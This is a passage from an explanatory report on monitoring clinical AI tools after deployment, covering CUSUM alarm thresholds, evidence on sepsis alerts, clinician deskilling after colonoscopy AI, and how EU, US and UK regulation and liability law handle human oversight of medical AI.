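| 9 | 56 | +3.5 | 19.0 |
| 10 | 57 | +4.5 | 23.5 (alarm) |

If the false alert rate rose to 55%, no single week would look alarming. A hospital that investigated only weeks with more than 65 false alerts, three standard deviations above normal, would take over a year on average to notice the rise.

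#### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold detects a real change sooner but produces more false alarms. For this example, the approximate averages are:

| Threshold | Time between false alarms if nothing has changed | Delay after a rise to 55% | Delay after a rise to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 years | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 20 | 6 years | 8 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 25 | 18 years | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |

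The choice of alarm threshold depends on how much a late alarm would harm patients and how much work a needless investigation would create for staff. The threshold should be lower for a chart of missed sepsis cases than for a chart of false alerts, because two extra weeks of missed sepsis could kill people, while slightly more false alerts may be tolerable for that long.

False alarms also add up across charts. If a hospital tracks 40 measures and each gives a false alarm about once every six years, the hospital will get a false alarm about every two months. Staff who investigate several and find nothing may start to dismiss later ones, as clinicians do after repeated false alerts about patients.

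Charts for small groups take longer to detect a change. If only 25 of the 100 checked alerts concern patients over 80, the same kind of chart would take about six months on average to detect a rise from 50% to 55% in that group. The nurse could check more alerts from patients in this group, but would then have to check fewer from everyone else or spend more time checking.

A CUSUM can only detect a change from the baseline, so it will not raise an alarm if the software was poor from the start. Someone has to approve any change to the baseline, or a hospital could reset it to a slightly worse level after each alarm until the AI was no longer safe.

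Hospitals have little evidence to help them choose among monitoring methods. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) described the evidence on specific methods as sparse and mixed. According to a later review of reviews, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, researchers still need to clarify which measures should trigger action.

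### Who acts on an alarm

An alarm protects patients only if someone has the authority to respond. Marcus Schabacker, the head of ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, told a conference in November 2026 that health systems should decide who has that authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates three decisions: overriding the AI for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use. It recommends drills to test the plan.

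Hospitals often leave these responsibilities vague. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls the result an "accountability vacuum", in which laws may apply but nobody has clearly taken on the job of monitoring and correcting the system. For a sepsis alert, a hospital could divide the work like this:

1. The clinician overrides the alert for her patient and reports the problem.
2. A named senior clinician, available at all hours, decides whether to suspend the alert without waiting for a committee.
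3. Technical staff look for a recent update, a broken data feed or a change in the patients.
4. Staff restore the last version that worked, repair the data feed, adjust the model or return to the way they worked before the AI.
5. Clinicians review the patients who may have been affected.
6. People who did not make the repair decide whether the alert can return, after running it silently on live data.

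The fourth step depends on the cause. Restoring an old version helps if an update introduced the fault, but not if the patients have changed, because the old version would be used on the same new patients. In that case, the hospital may have to recalibrate the model, adjusting its risk estimates to match local results. Models differ in how much local adjustment they need. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of software that predicts sepsis after surgery, reports that local adaptation improved one model, PERISCOPE, while another, GloSSI, remained comparatively stable in new settings.

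Staff also need records to find out what went wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends recording the software version, the relevant input and output, and the clinician's interpretation when the output materially affects care. Without the version number, a hospital may not be able to tell which patients an update affected.

Switching the AI off can harm patients. If a sepsis alert finds many patients early but also raises too many false alarms, suspending it may do more harm than leaving it on for another week. Whoever makes the decision should compare care with the AI to the care staff would provide without it, bearing in mind that staff may be less good at working without it than they were before it was introduced.

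### Sepsis alerts that failed and alerts that seem to help

The alert that Michigan switched off in 2020 came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model behind the alert. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 stays at Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63 (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2021). The model would have raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

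A hospital that tracked only alerts and overrides would have known that most alerts were false, but would not have seen the roughly 1,700 missed cases. Wong and colleagues found those cases by looking for sepsis in every patient, including those the software had not flagged. Epic later changed the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data.

Later evaluations of other alerts are more encouraging. In 2022, Roy Adams, Suchi Saria and colleagues reported on TREWS, an alert used at five US hospitals. It flagged 6,877 patients with sepsis before they received antibiotics. The adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than among the others. But the study did not randomise how quickly clinicians responded, and they may have responded faster on well-staffed wards or to patients whose illness was easier to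 recognise and treat.

A 2024 study of another system, COMPOSER, compared patients in two San Diego emergency departments before and after its introduction. The death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points. An alert can also lead doctors to diagnose milder cases, which lowers this rate without saving anyone. If 100 of 1,000 sepsis patients die and doctors then diagnose another 100 who would have recovered anyway, the death rate falls from 10% to 9.1%.

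Yaseen Arabi and colleagues avoided this problem in a randomised trial in Saudi Arabia, also published in 2024. They switched on a sepsis alert in 45 hospital wards in random order and counted deaths among all 60,055 patients, whether or not anyone diagnosed sepsis. After adjustment, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert. The alert used a simple score based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness, so the trial supports early warnings in general but doesn't show that a more complex AI would do better.

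### When treatment makes a correct warning look false

A good sepsis alert can look worse once clinicians begin to act on it. Suppose it flags 100 patients during a silent trial, and 40 of them deteriorate, as do 10 patients it didn't flag. The hospital then shows the alerts to clinicians, who promptly treat 80% of the flagged patients, and treatment prevents half of the deteriorations that would otherwise have occurred in the treated group.

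| | Silent trial | Clinicians act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 24 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that look false | 60% | 76% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 71% |
| All patients who deteriorate | 50 | 34 |

Although the software has not changed and 16 patients have avoided serious illness, a CUSUM chart of apparently false alerts would soon signal a problem. Retraining the model on the new data could make it worse, because it would learn that patients with these warning signs usually recover, and might then stop flagging them.

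The bias can also make the AI look more accurate than it is. Some definitions of sepsis require that a doctor has ordered blood cultures and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both for a patient with a harmless fever, the hospital may count the alert as correct.

Clinicians' suspicions can also make an alert look more useful than it is. Fahad Kamran, Jenna Wiens and colleagues tested Epic's model again at Michigan in 2024. When they included predictions from the whole hospital stay, the model gave higher scores to patients with sepsis than to those without 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they excluded predictions made after the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Chance alone would give 50%. The model was probably picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, in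 which case they would have learned little from its warnings.

A hospital can reduce these problems but not fully solve them. Reviewers can judge each alert from the information available when it appeared, without knowing what happened next. The hospital can also count deaths among all patients, as the Saudi trial did, though other changes in care affect that number too. Randomly withholding some alerts and comparing patients' outcomes would give the clearest evidence, but that is hard to justify when an alert might save a life. It may be acceptable for borderline scores, where nobody knows whether an alert helps.

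#### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Sepsis develops within days, but a missed thyroid cancer may go unnoticed for years. If confirming a missed diagnosis takes a year and the CUSUM needs another eight weeks of results, the hospital will learn of a fault about 14 months after it began, by which time the developer may have replaced the software.

Hospitals never learn some patients' outcomes, because patients may go elsewhere and clinicians rarely order further tests when the AI and the doctor both classify a nodule as benign. The known outcomes therefore come mostly from patients already suspected of having cancer, which makes the AI's sensitivity look too high.

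Finding the cases the AI missed requires checking many of the patients it cleared. If the AI misses one sepsis case per 200 patients it clears, a random sample of 200 would contain only one on average. The hospital can find more by oversampling patients whose scores fall just below the alert threshold, then weighting the results to represent all the patients the AI cleared. It still has to check some patients with very low scores, where missed cases are least expected.

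### Clinicians can lose skill

Clinicians can start catching a smaller share of the AI's errors even if the AI stays the same. More errors then reach patients, but a hospital that monitors only the software sees no change.

One cause could be deskilling, the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after a period of working with AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

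Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published the study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025. Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021, and doctors then performed some examinations with it and some without. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

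| | Examinations | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In *Flight rules for clinical AI*, Ong, Merle and colleagues consider a fall this large important for the risk of bowel cancer after an apparently clear examination. They cautiously interpret it as a possible sign of dependence on the AI.

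The study was observational, so other changes may explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a clinical AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards. The heavier workload alone might have led doctors to find fewer adenomas. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

The last row of the table is another reason for doubt. Colonoscopy AI usually raises detection, but doctors using it found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than the same centres had found without AI a few months earlier. The gap could be due to chance, or something could have made adenomas harder to find, or less common, in both groups after the AI was introduced.

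Even if AI caused the fall, three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the AI's prompts and become less attentive without them. That would harm patients just as much, but it might be easier to reverse. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, test all of them without it, then test them again after a few months of unaided work. The last test would help distinguish lost skill from a temporary habit.

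For younger clinicians, Ong and colleagues are more worried about "never skilling", in which trainees rely on AI before they have learned to do the task themselves. Comparing doctors before and after AI is introduced can't measure this, because trainees have no earlier level of skill to compare with. Ong and colleagues suggest that hospitals might restrict trainees' access to AI until they are competent without it.

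### What aviation does about lost skills

Pilots faced these problems decades before doctors did. Automation made flying safer, but some pilots became so dependent on it that a senior colleague called them "children of the magenta line", after the computer-drawn course on their displays. In 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 wrongly set the system that controlled engine thrust and relied on it to maintain speed. The aircraft slowed too much and crashed at San Francisco.

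Ong and colleagues, who include members of Lufthansa's flight safety department, report that airlines respond by encouraging pilots to fly manually when the weather is good or the workload is low. Pilots also have to train regularly in simulators, including 48 hours every three years under European Union rules. When pilots no longer understand what the automation is doing, they reduce it step by step or switch it off.

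Ong and colleagues give the British eye-screening programme for people with diabetes as a rare example in medicine of regularly testing the accuracy of the people who grade images. They propose a minimum amount of practice without AI, simulations in which the AI fails, and unannounced periods without it. The American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026) repeats ECRI's advice to include regular skill assessments in staff training.

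Pilots can practise manual flying in good weather with little risk to passengers, but if AI helps doctors find more adenomas, every patient they examine without it may receive worse care. For scans, a hospital can avoid this problem by having clinicians record their answer before they see the AI's. The hospital can then measure their unaided ability on every case, and patients still benefit from the AI. This is harder to arrange in colonoscopy because the AI works during the examination.

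Routine work may also take too long to reveal a decline in one clinician's skill. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in a doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations by that doctor before the change and another 820 after it. The 19 doctors in the Polish study averaged about 42 before and 34 after. A test using stored videos could include many more adenomas per hour, especially the small, flat ones that doctors often miss. It would measure whether a doctor recognises an adenoma on the screen, but not whether she moves the camera well enough to find it.

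Regularly testing clinicians without AI also helps locate a fault. If their results without AI are stable but their results with it get worse, the likely cause is the software or the way staff use it. Ong and colleagues suggest using cases handled without AI as a baseline for detecting drift in both the AI and the clinician.

### How much monitoring hospitals do

A 2026 review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found that none reported a formal arrangement for continuing clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing (Yesil, 2026, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*). The researchers published a six-point checklist to address this.

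The article's title overstates the evidence. A hospital may have oversight that the study doesn't mention, particularly if the researchers finished writing soon after launch. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 deployments had been chosen at random, finding no such arrangement among them would be compatible with up to about 22% of all deployments having one. The review is still a bad sign, because people who publish studies of their AI probably take more care over it than most.

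*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals, 58.1% of which monitored AI after implementation in 2024. Most of the hospitals that monitored AI had no continuous way to detect drift. These figures predate much of the recent growth in medical AI. They also concern monitoring of the software, so a hospital could be counted without ever measuring how many errors its clinicians catch.

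Many hospitals also lack good evidence of what the AI should achieve for patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and published papers for every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. A hospital using one of the other 1,354 can check whether these outcomes have changed since it adopted the device, but has no trial result to compare them with.

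#### Incident reports and the FDA's contract with ECRI

Incident reports are another source of information. In August 2026, ECRI expanded its network for reporting medical device problems to include AI. ECRI investigates the reports and tells the people who submitted them what it found. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes a survey of 124 people responsible for safety and quality. Nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% reported an AI error that reached a patient or affected care.

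Those percentages can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many outputs the respondents' organisations handled or how many errors went unnoticed. Incident reports, like overrides, depend on somebody recognising the error first. A doctor who agrees with an AI that has missed a cancer has no reason to file a report.

The FDA's reporting form is also poorly suited to AI. In a letter to the agency, AHA points out that the form only has categories for malfunction, injury or death. A gradual loss of accuracy might not fit any of these until someone was hurt. AHA suggests adding fields for an algorithm's stability and for differences between the patients in its training data and those it now serves.

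The FDA has hired ECRI to help build a more systematic way of monitoring AI devices, under a contract that ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. Schabacker had said in November that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform over time in clinical use, but he gave no timetable or contract value. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) describes a plan that includes an advisory group of hospitals, more than 12 months of data from devices in use, independent evaluation reports and public dashboards. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, so the dashboards are probably at least a year away.

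Pooling data from many hospitals would help most in detecting rare errors and errors that affect small groups of patients, which a single hospital's chart is slow to reveal. It could also show whether a fault follows a software version or occurs at only one site. But if the system collects only the AI's outputs and the patients' diagnoses, it will miss changes in the clinicians' behavior and skills. To measure those, hospitals would also have to send ECRI the clinician's decision before and after seeing the AI's output, the time she spent on it and the results of any unaided tests. Schabacker seems aware of this gap, since he told the conference that a hospital cannot learn how often its reviewers catch serious errors from a brief glance at an X-ray.

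## What regulators require and who is liable

Regulators in the European Union, the United States and Britain all expect clinicians to oversee medical AI, but none of them sets a minimum rate at which clinicians must catch its errors or requires hospitals to measure that rate. Their rules mostly concern whether clinicians are able to catch errors, and much less whether they actually do.

| Regime | What it demands of oversight | Evidence that the oversight works |
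|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers design for oversight, and hospitals assign trained staff with authority | An assessment of the oversight measures, with no set measure of error detection |
| US exemption for decision support | A clinician can review the basis of each recommendation | None |
| US device review | Depends on the intended use | Sometimes a study of clinicians using the software, especially for imaging |
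| UK device and NHS safety rules | Developers and NHS organisations identify hazards and control them | A reasoned safety case, with no set measure of error detection |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems. Medical software is high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale, as it does for most software for diagnosis or treatment.

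Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. How much the maker has to do depends on the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, report serious incidents, suspend use if it has reason to think the system is dangerous, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Six months is short when a thyroid cancer may go unnoticed for years, although other medical-record rules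 may require a hospital to keep some of the information longer.

The two articles clearly cover three of the four conditions for meaningful control, namely knowledge, authority and the ability to intervene. They do not mention the fourth, time. A hospital could argue that it has complied by training its radiologists and giving them an override button, even if they have only a few seconds per scan. A regulator could reply that "support" includes enough time, but the wording is ambiguous.

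The Act does require makers to test their systems against its requirements and to include an assessment of the oversight measures in their technical documents. But a maker could presumably meet that duty with a usability test showing that clinicians understand the display and can find the override button. Neither article requires tests with planted errors or a comparison between the human-AI team and the AI alone.

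The EU's Medical Device Regulation applies alongside the Act. It already requires makers to have clinical evidence that a device performs as intended in normal use, and one outside body can check both sets of requirements together. For software meant to assist a radiologist, that evidence could include a study of radiologists using it, but the regulation does not explicitly require makers to measure how often radiologists catch the software's errors.

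Under an amendment that negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026, hospitals' new duties for AI in medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 as the Act originally set. The European Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including the triage of emergency patients, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by these dates generally have to comply only after a significant change in design.

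Articles 14 and 26 may never apply directly to most medical devices. In December 2025, the Commission proposed revising device law to move devices into the part of the Act where the high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Oversight duties would then depend on what the Commission added to the device rules.

### The US exemption for software a clinician can check

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check the software can take it out of device regulation altogether. Under a 2016 law, decision support is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

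1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general information such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional or makes recommendations to her.
4. She can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on it.

Thyroid ultrasound software fails the first condition, so it remains a device. Software that reads a patient's notes and suggests a different blood-pressure drug could meet all four.

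The FDA revised its guidance on this rule in January 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), one consideration is whether the software is meant to support a professional's judgement or to replace or direct it. In the revision, the FDA also says it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. A single recommendation is not necessarily harder to check than several. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists missed more of GPT-4's errors when they saw a list of five diagnoses.

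The fourth condition concerns what the clinician can do. Two products can both qualify if each explains its recommendations well enough, even if clinicians catch 80% of one product's errors and 10% of the other's. Exempt software needs no FDA review, so nobody has to show the agency that the clinician's check works, although that check is part of the reason for the exemption.

Some states regulate how clinicians use AI. Texas has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis since September 2025, provided they review the records it creates, but does not ask how many errors that review catches.

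### Judging the human-AI team

For software that does count as a device, the FDA has endorsed the better principle of focusing on the performance of the human-AI team, instead of the model alone, when there is a human in the loop. This is one of ten nonbinding guiding principles for medical machine learning that the FDA published with its Canadian and British counterparts in 2021. The FDA's guidance on imaging software comes closest to applying this principle, but the guidance recommends comparing clinicians with and without the software, and that comparison can't show whether the clinicians make the software safer.

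Generative AI makes this kind of testing harder because it accepts open-ended questions and can answer the same question in different ways. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency's web page describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers.

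The FDA has little experience with generative AI devices. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none using generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, counts one, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, which may explain the different counts.

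### The two axes of the FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's proposed framework rates each function of a device on two axes. The activity axis has four levels: giving non-directive information, such as a risk score for heart disease; directing someone towards an action; acting under a clinician's supervision; and acting with full autonomy. The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. These examples from the paper show why both matter:

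| Activity | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment after a stroke |

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance. According to Innolitics, adding "talk to your doctor" to advice would not make it less directive. The agency would also assess whole conversations, because a chat can gradually shift from general information to instructions for the patient. Functions for patients might rank higher on the consequences axis, since patients usually can't check the answer. Missing an emergency and sending everyone to the emergency department would both count as failures.

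*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risk, which defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. On this reading, a device that acts autonomously is riskier because fewer people are there to stop its mistakes.

That assumes supervision stops a useful share of wrong actions. If supervisors did no better than the junior clinicians who found only 15.8% of GPT-4o's false statements, about 84 of every 100 wrong actions would go ahead. A device should therefore get credit for supervision only in proportion to the share of wrong actions its supervisors have been shown to catch.

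The grid also does not settle which functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how it relates to the three risk classes in US law, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

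### Testing software like a trainee doctor

The FDA suggests testing generative AI on a broad range of competencies before release and checking it again afterwards, much as examiners assess medical students without testing them on every patient they may meet. RAPS reports that the test would cover the finished product as users receive it, not just the underlying model.

The first part is benchmarking, which means running the product through a large number of standard tests without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, which fall into four groups:

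- **Safety:** recognising emergencies, staying within the permitted task, and admitting uncertainty.
- **Clinical proficiency:** medical knowledge, gathering information, calculating doses, and communicating clearly.
- **Generalisability:** giving reliable answers when the wording changes, and working equally well for different groups of patients.
- **Agentic conduct:** planning safely, noticing errors in the tools it uses, and pausing for a human before an irreversible step.

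Automation bias is classified under communication, and false confidence counts as a safety failure. Both affect how easily a clinician can catch a mistake, but a benchmark that doesn't involve clinicians can only measure features of the output that might mislead them.

For the second part, clinical confirmation, the FDA describes five approaches: testing on past patients' data, a silent trial, conversations with actors, having clinicians assess the output on real cases, and a prospective study. It would not require a prospective study for every device. A developer could therefore confirm a supervised device through past data and a silent trial, neither of which measures how its supervisors respond.

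The choice of comparison could fill that gap. According to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the FDA might compare a device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. It might assess either the human-AI team or the device alone, depending on the intended use. Assessing both would be better for a supervised device.

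The median clinician is also a debatable standard. A device that matches her average score may make mistakes that she would never make, and if thousands of clinics use the same device, they all share those mistakes. The FDA also asks whether the device should be compared with a generalist or a specialist.

### Could monitoring replace evidence before approval?

The FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more closely after release. Of the agency's proposals, this would have the largest practical effect. Makers might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift. The agency also asks whether software could do some of this monitoring.

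Innolitics strongly favours the trade. It argues that a study before approval tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has any revenue. Monitoring continues as the product and its patients change, and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest, since it helps companies through FDA review, but the argument about changing products is sound. A developer that builds on another company's language model may not control when that model changes. The FDA has suggested a voluntary, confidential file in which model developers would describe their models and commit to announcing updates, but concedes they have limited incentive to take part.

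However, monitoring finds errors only after patients have been exposed to them. Suppose a device handles 10,000 patients a month and makes a serious error in one case per 1,000. Independent clinicians review 2% of cases and recognise half the errors they see. They would take ten months on average to find the first serious error, by which time the device would have made about 100. Testing the device on 3,000 cases before release would have had about a 78% chance of revealing at least one, even if the reviewers also missed half the errors they saw.

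The trade makes more sense when errors show up quickly and do little lasting damage, as with an acne cream, than when the error is a missed cancer. It also requires someone with the power to withdraw the product. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may require new legal authority. Lenz also says the FDA has accepted this kind of trade in earlier guidance but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

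### Disagreements in the comments

RAPS's *GenAI* (2026) reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. One dispute is over who should be responsible for generative AI medical devices. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. MedTech Dive notes that the discussion paper already makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring but leaves possible roles for clinicians, hospitals and insurers.

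Businesses object more to how the FDA would use the grid. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two axes to decide how much evidence a device needs, but not to create a new classification system. The Chamber says the line between informing and directing is unclear, and worries that a small change in how a company describes its product could greatly change the regulatory burden. For example, thyroid software that displays a 70% risk of cancer in red is formally only providing information, but many clinicians would read it as advice to order a biopsy.

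The Chamber also rejects the assumption that software is riskier just because patients use it. It wants the FDA to consider every step from the software's output to the action taken, including whether a human reviews the output and how qualified that person is. This approach is right, but the presence of a qualified reviewer is weak evidence of safety. In the 2023 mammogram experiment, wrong AI suggestions sharply reduced the accuracy of 27 qualified radiologists.

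The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it fears implies general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks that show where a system is reliable and where it is not. The distinction matters because a doctor who passes an exam has usually learned related things that the exam didn't cover, whereas an AI can do very well on hard questions and fail an easy one.

Stakeholders already disagreed about monitoring before this consultation. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its pathways. In response to a separate FDA request, AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements and recommended risk-based ones instead, according to MedTech Dive.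 Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still too loose and that vendors do not always keep their products working well.

### The United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical AI mainly under device rules from 2002, which allow makers of some clinical software to certify it themselves. The agency has said it intends to move many AI products into higher risk classes, where an outside body would have to assess them. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents.

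In England, two NHS safety standards come closer to treating oversight as part of the care pathway. One applies to developers and the other to organisations that use their software. Both developers and user organisations must appoint a qualified clinician as safety officer, list the ways the software could harm patients, and explain in a safety case how they control those risks. A hospital can list a clinician's review as one of the controls, but the standards do not require it to measure how often that review catches errors.

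The government is reconsidering these arrangements. In September 2025, the MHRA launched a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, chairs it. The agency also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which developers test difficult products with regulators and the NHS. The Airlock would be a good place to try planted-error tests before making them a requirement.

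Regulators may not need a new law to ask for such tests. ISO 14971, which device makers in all three jurisdictions commonly follow, requires them to verify that each risk control is effective. If a maker's risk file relies on a clinician to catch cancers the AI misses, a regulator could reasonably ask what share of them the clinician catches.

### The clinician's double exposure

The Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license and discipline US doctors, has a 2024 policy that holds doctors who choose to use AI accountable for how they respond to its recommendations. Under the policy, doctors should be ready to explain why they did or did not follow a recommendation. The policy does not bind individual boards, and Utah has relaxed some conduct rules for its prescribing pilot programs.

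Under ordinary malpractice law, a doctor is liable if her care falls below the professional standard and injures the patient. If she follows a wrong AI output, the patient's lawyer can argue that a competent doctor would have caught the mistake. If she overrides a correct one, the lawyer can show the jury a record of the software's warning.

An experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, suggests that such a record can hurt a radiologist's defense. American adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with about 56% when the radiologist had worked without AI and 50% when the AI had also missed it. The effect in court could be larger or smaller, because real jurors would hear experts from both sides and discuss the case.

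Fear of that record could distort a clinician's decisions. In the earlier example, where 5% of a clinic's nodules are malignant, an endocrinologist who ordered a biopsy after every flag would protect herself against one kind of lawsuit but order needless biopsies for 146 of every 1,000 nodules. The law can also discourage doctors from using good advice. In a 2019 *JAMA* article, W. Nicholson Price II, Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen argued that the law protects doctors best when they follow standard care, and so encourages them to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway.

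### Moving liability to hospitals and developers

Price, the law professor who wants policymakers to rely less on individual clinicians, wrote *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (2024) with Cohen. They recommend making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems. A hospital chooses the software, sets the workload and can spot faults across thousands of patients. But it must also have the information it needs to adapt and monitor the software. They argue that if the developer keeps that information secret, liability should shift to the developer.

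This would give hospitals a financial reason to measure how well clinicians check the AI and to give them enough time to do it. It would also address part of the provider groups' complaint to the FDA. Developers know the most about their software, but they can't control whether a clinic gives a radiologist thirty seconds or three minutes per scan.

Suing a developer is difficult in the United States. Courts have not consistently treated software as a product, and a maker that has adequately warned the doctor usually doesn't have to warn the patient directly. European law is making such suits easier. A new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software. Patients must prove that a defect harmed them, but not that the maker was careless, and a court may presume the defect in some technically complex cases. A clinician's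 failure to catch the error doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient.

### The case for keeping the duty with clinicians

There are good reasons to keep clinicians responsible. One argument is that someone must be accountable for choices about a particular patient's risks. Another is that the clinician is often the only person who can discover that the AI's information is wrong, as when a patient mentions radiation treatment that was missing from the scan request. A doctor who faces no consequences for ignoring such a detail has one less reason to act on it.

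Malpractice law gives injured patients an established way to seek compensation, and US doctors usually carry insurance against such claims. If lawmakers removed doctors' liability before making hospitals or developers liable, some patients could have nobody to sue. Making hospitals liable need not create that gap, since hospitals in many countries already pay for their employees' negligence. Licensing boards can still discipline careless doctors.

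The weight this case deserves depends on what the clinician could have done. An endocrinologist who has the scan, the patient's history and twenty minutes can fairly be held responsible for approving a biopsy of an obvious cyst. If her hospital gave her thirty seconds and no information about the software's weakness with cysts, holding her solely responsible would give the people who set those conditions little reason to change them.
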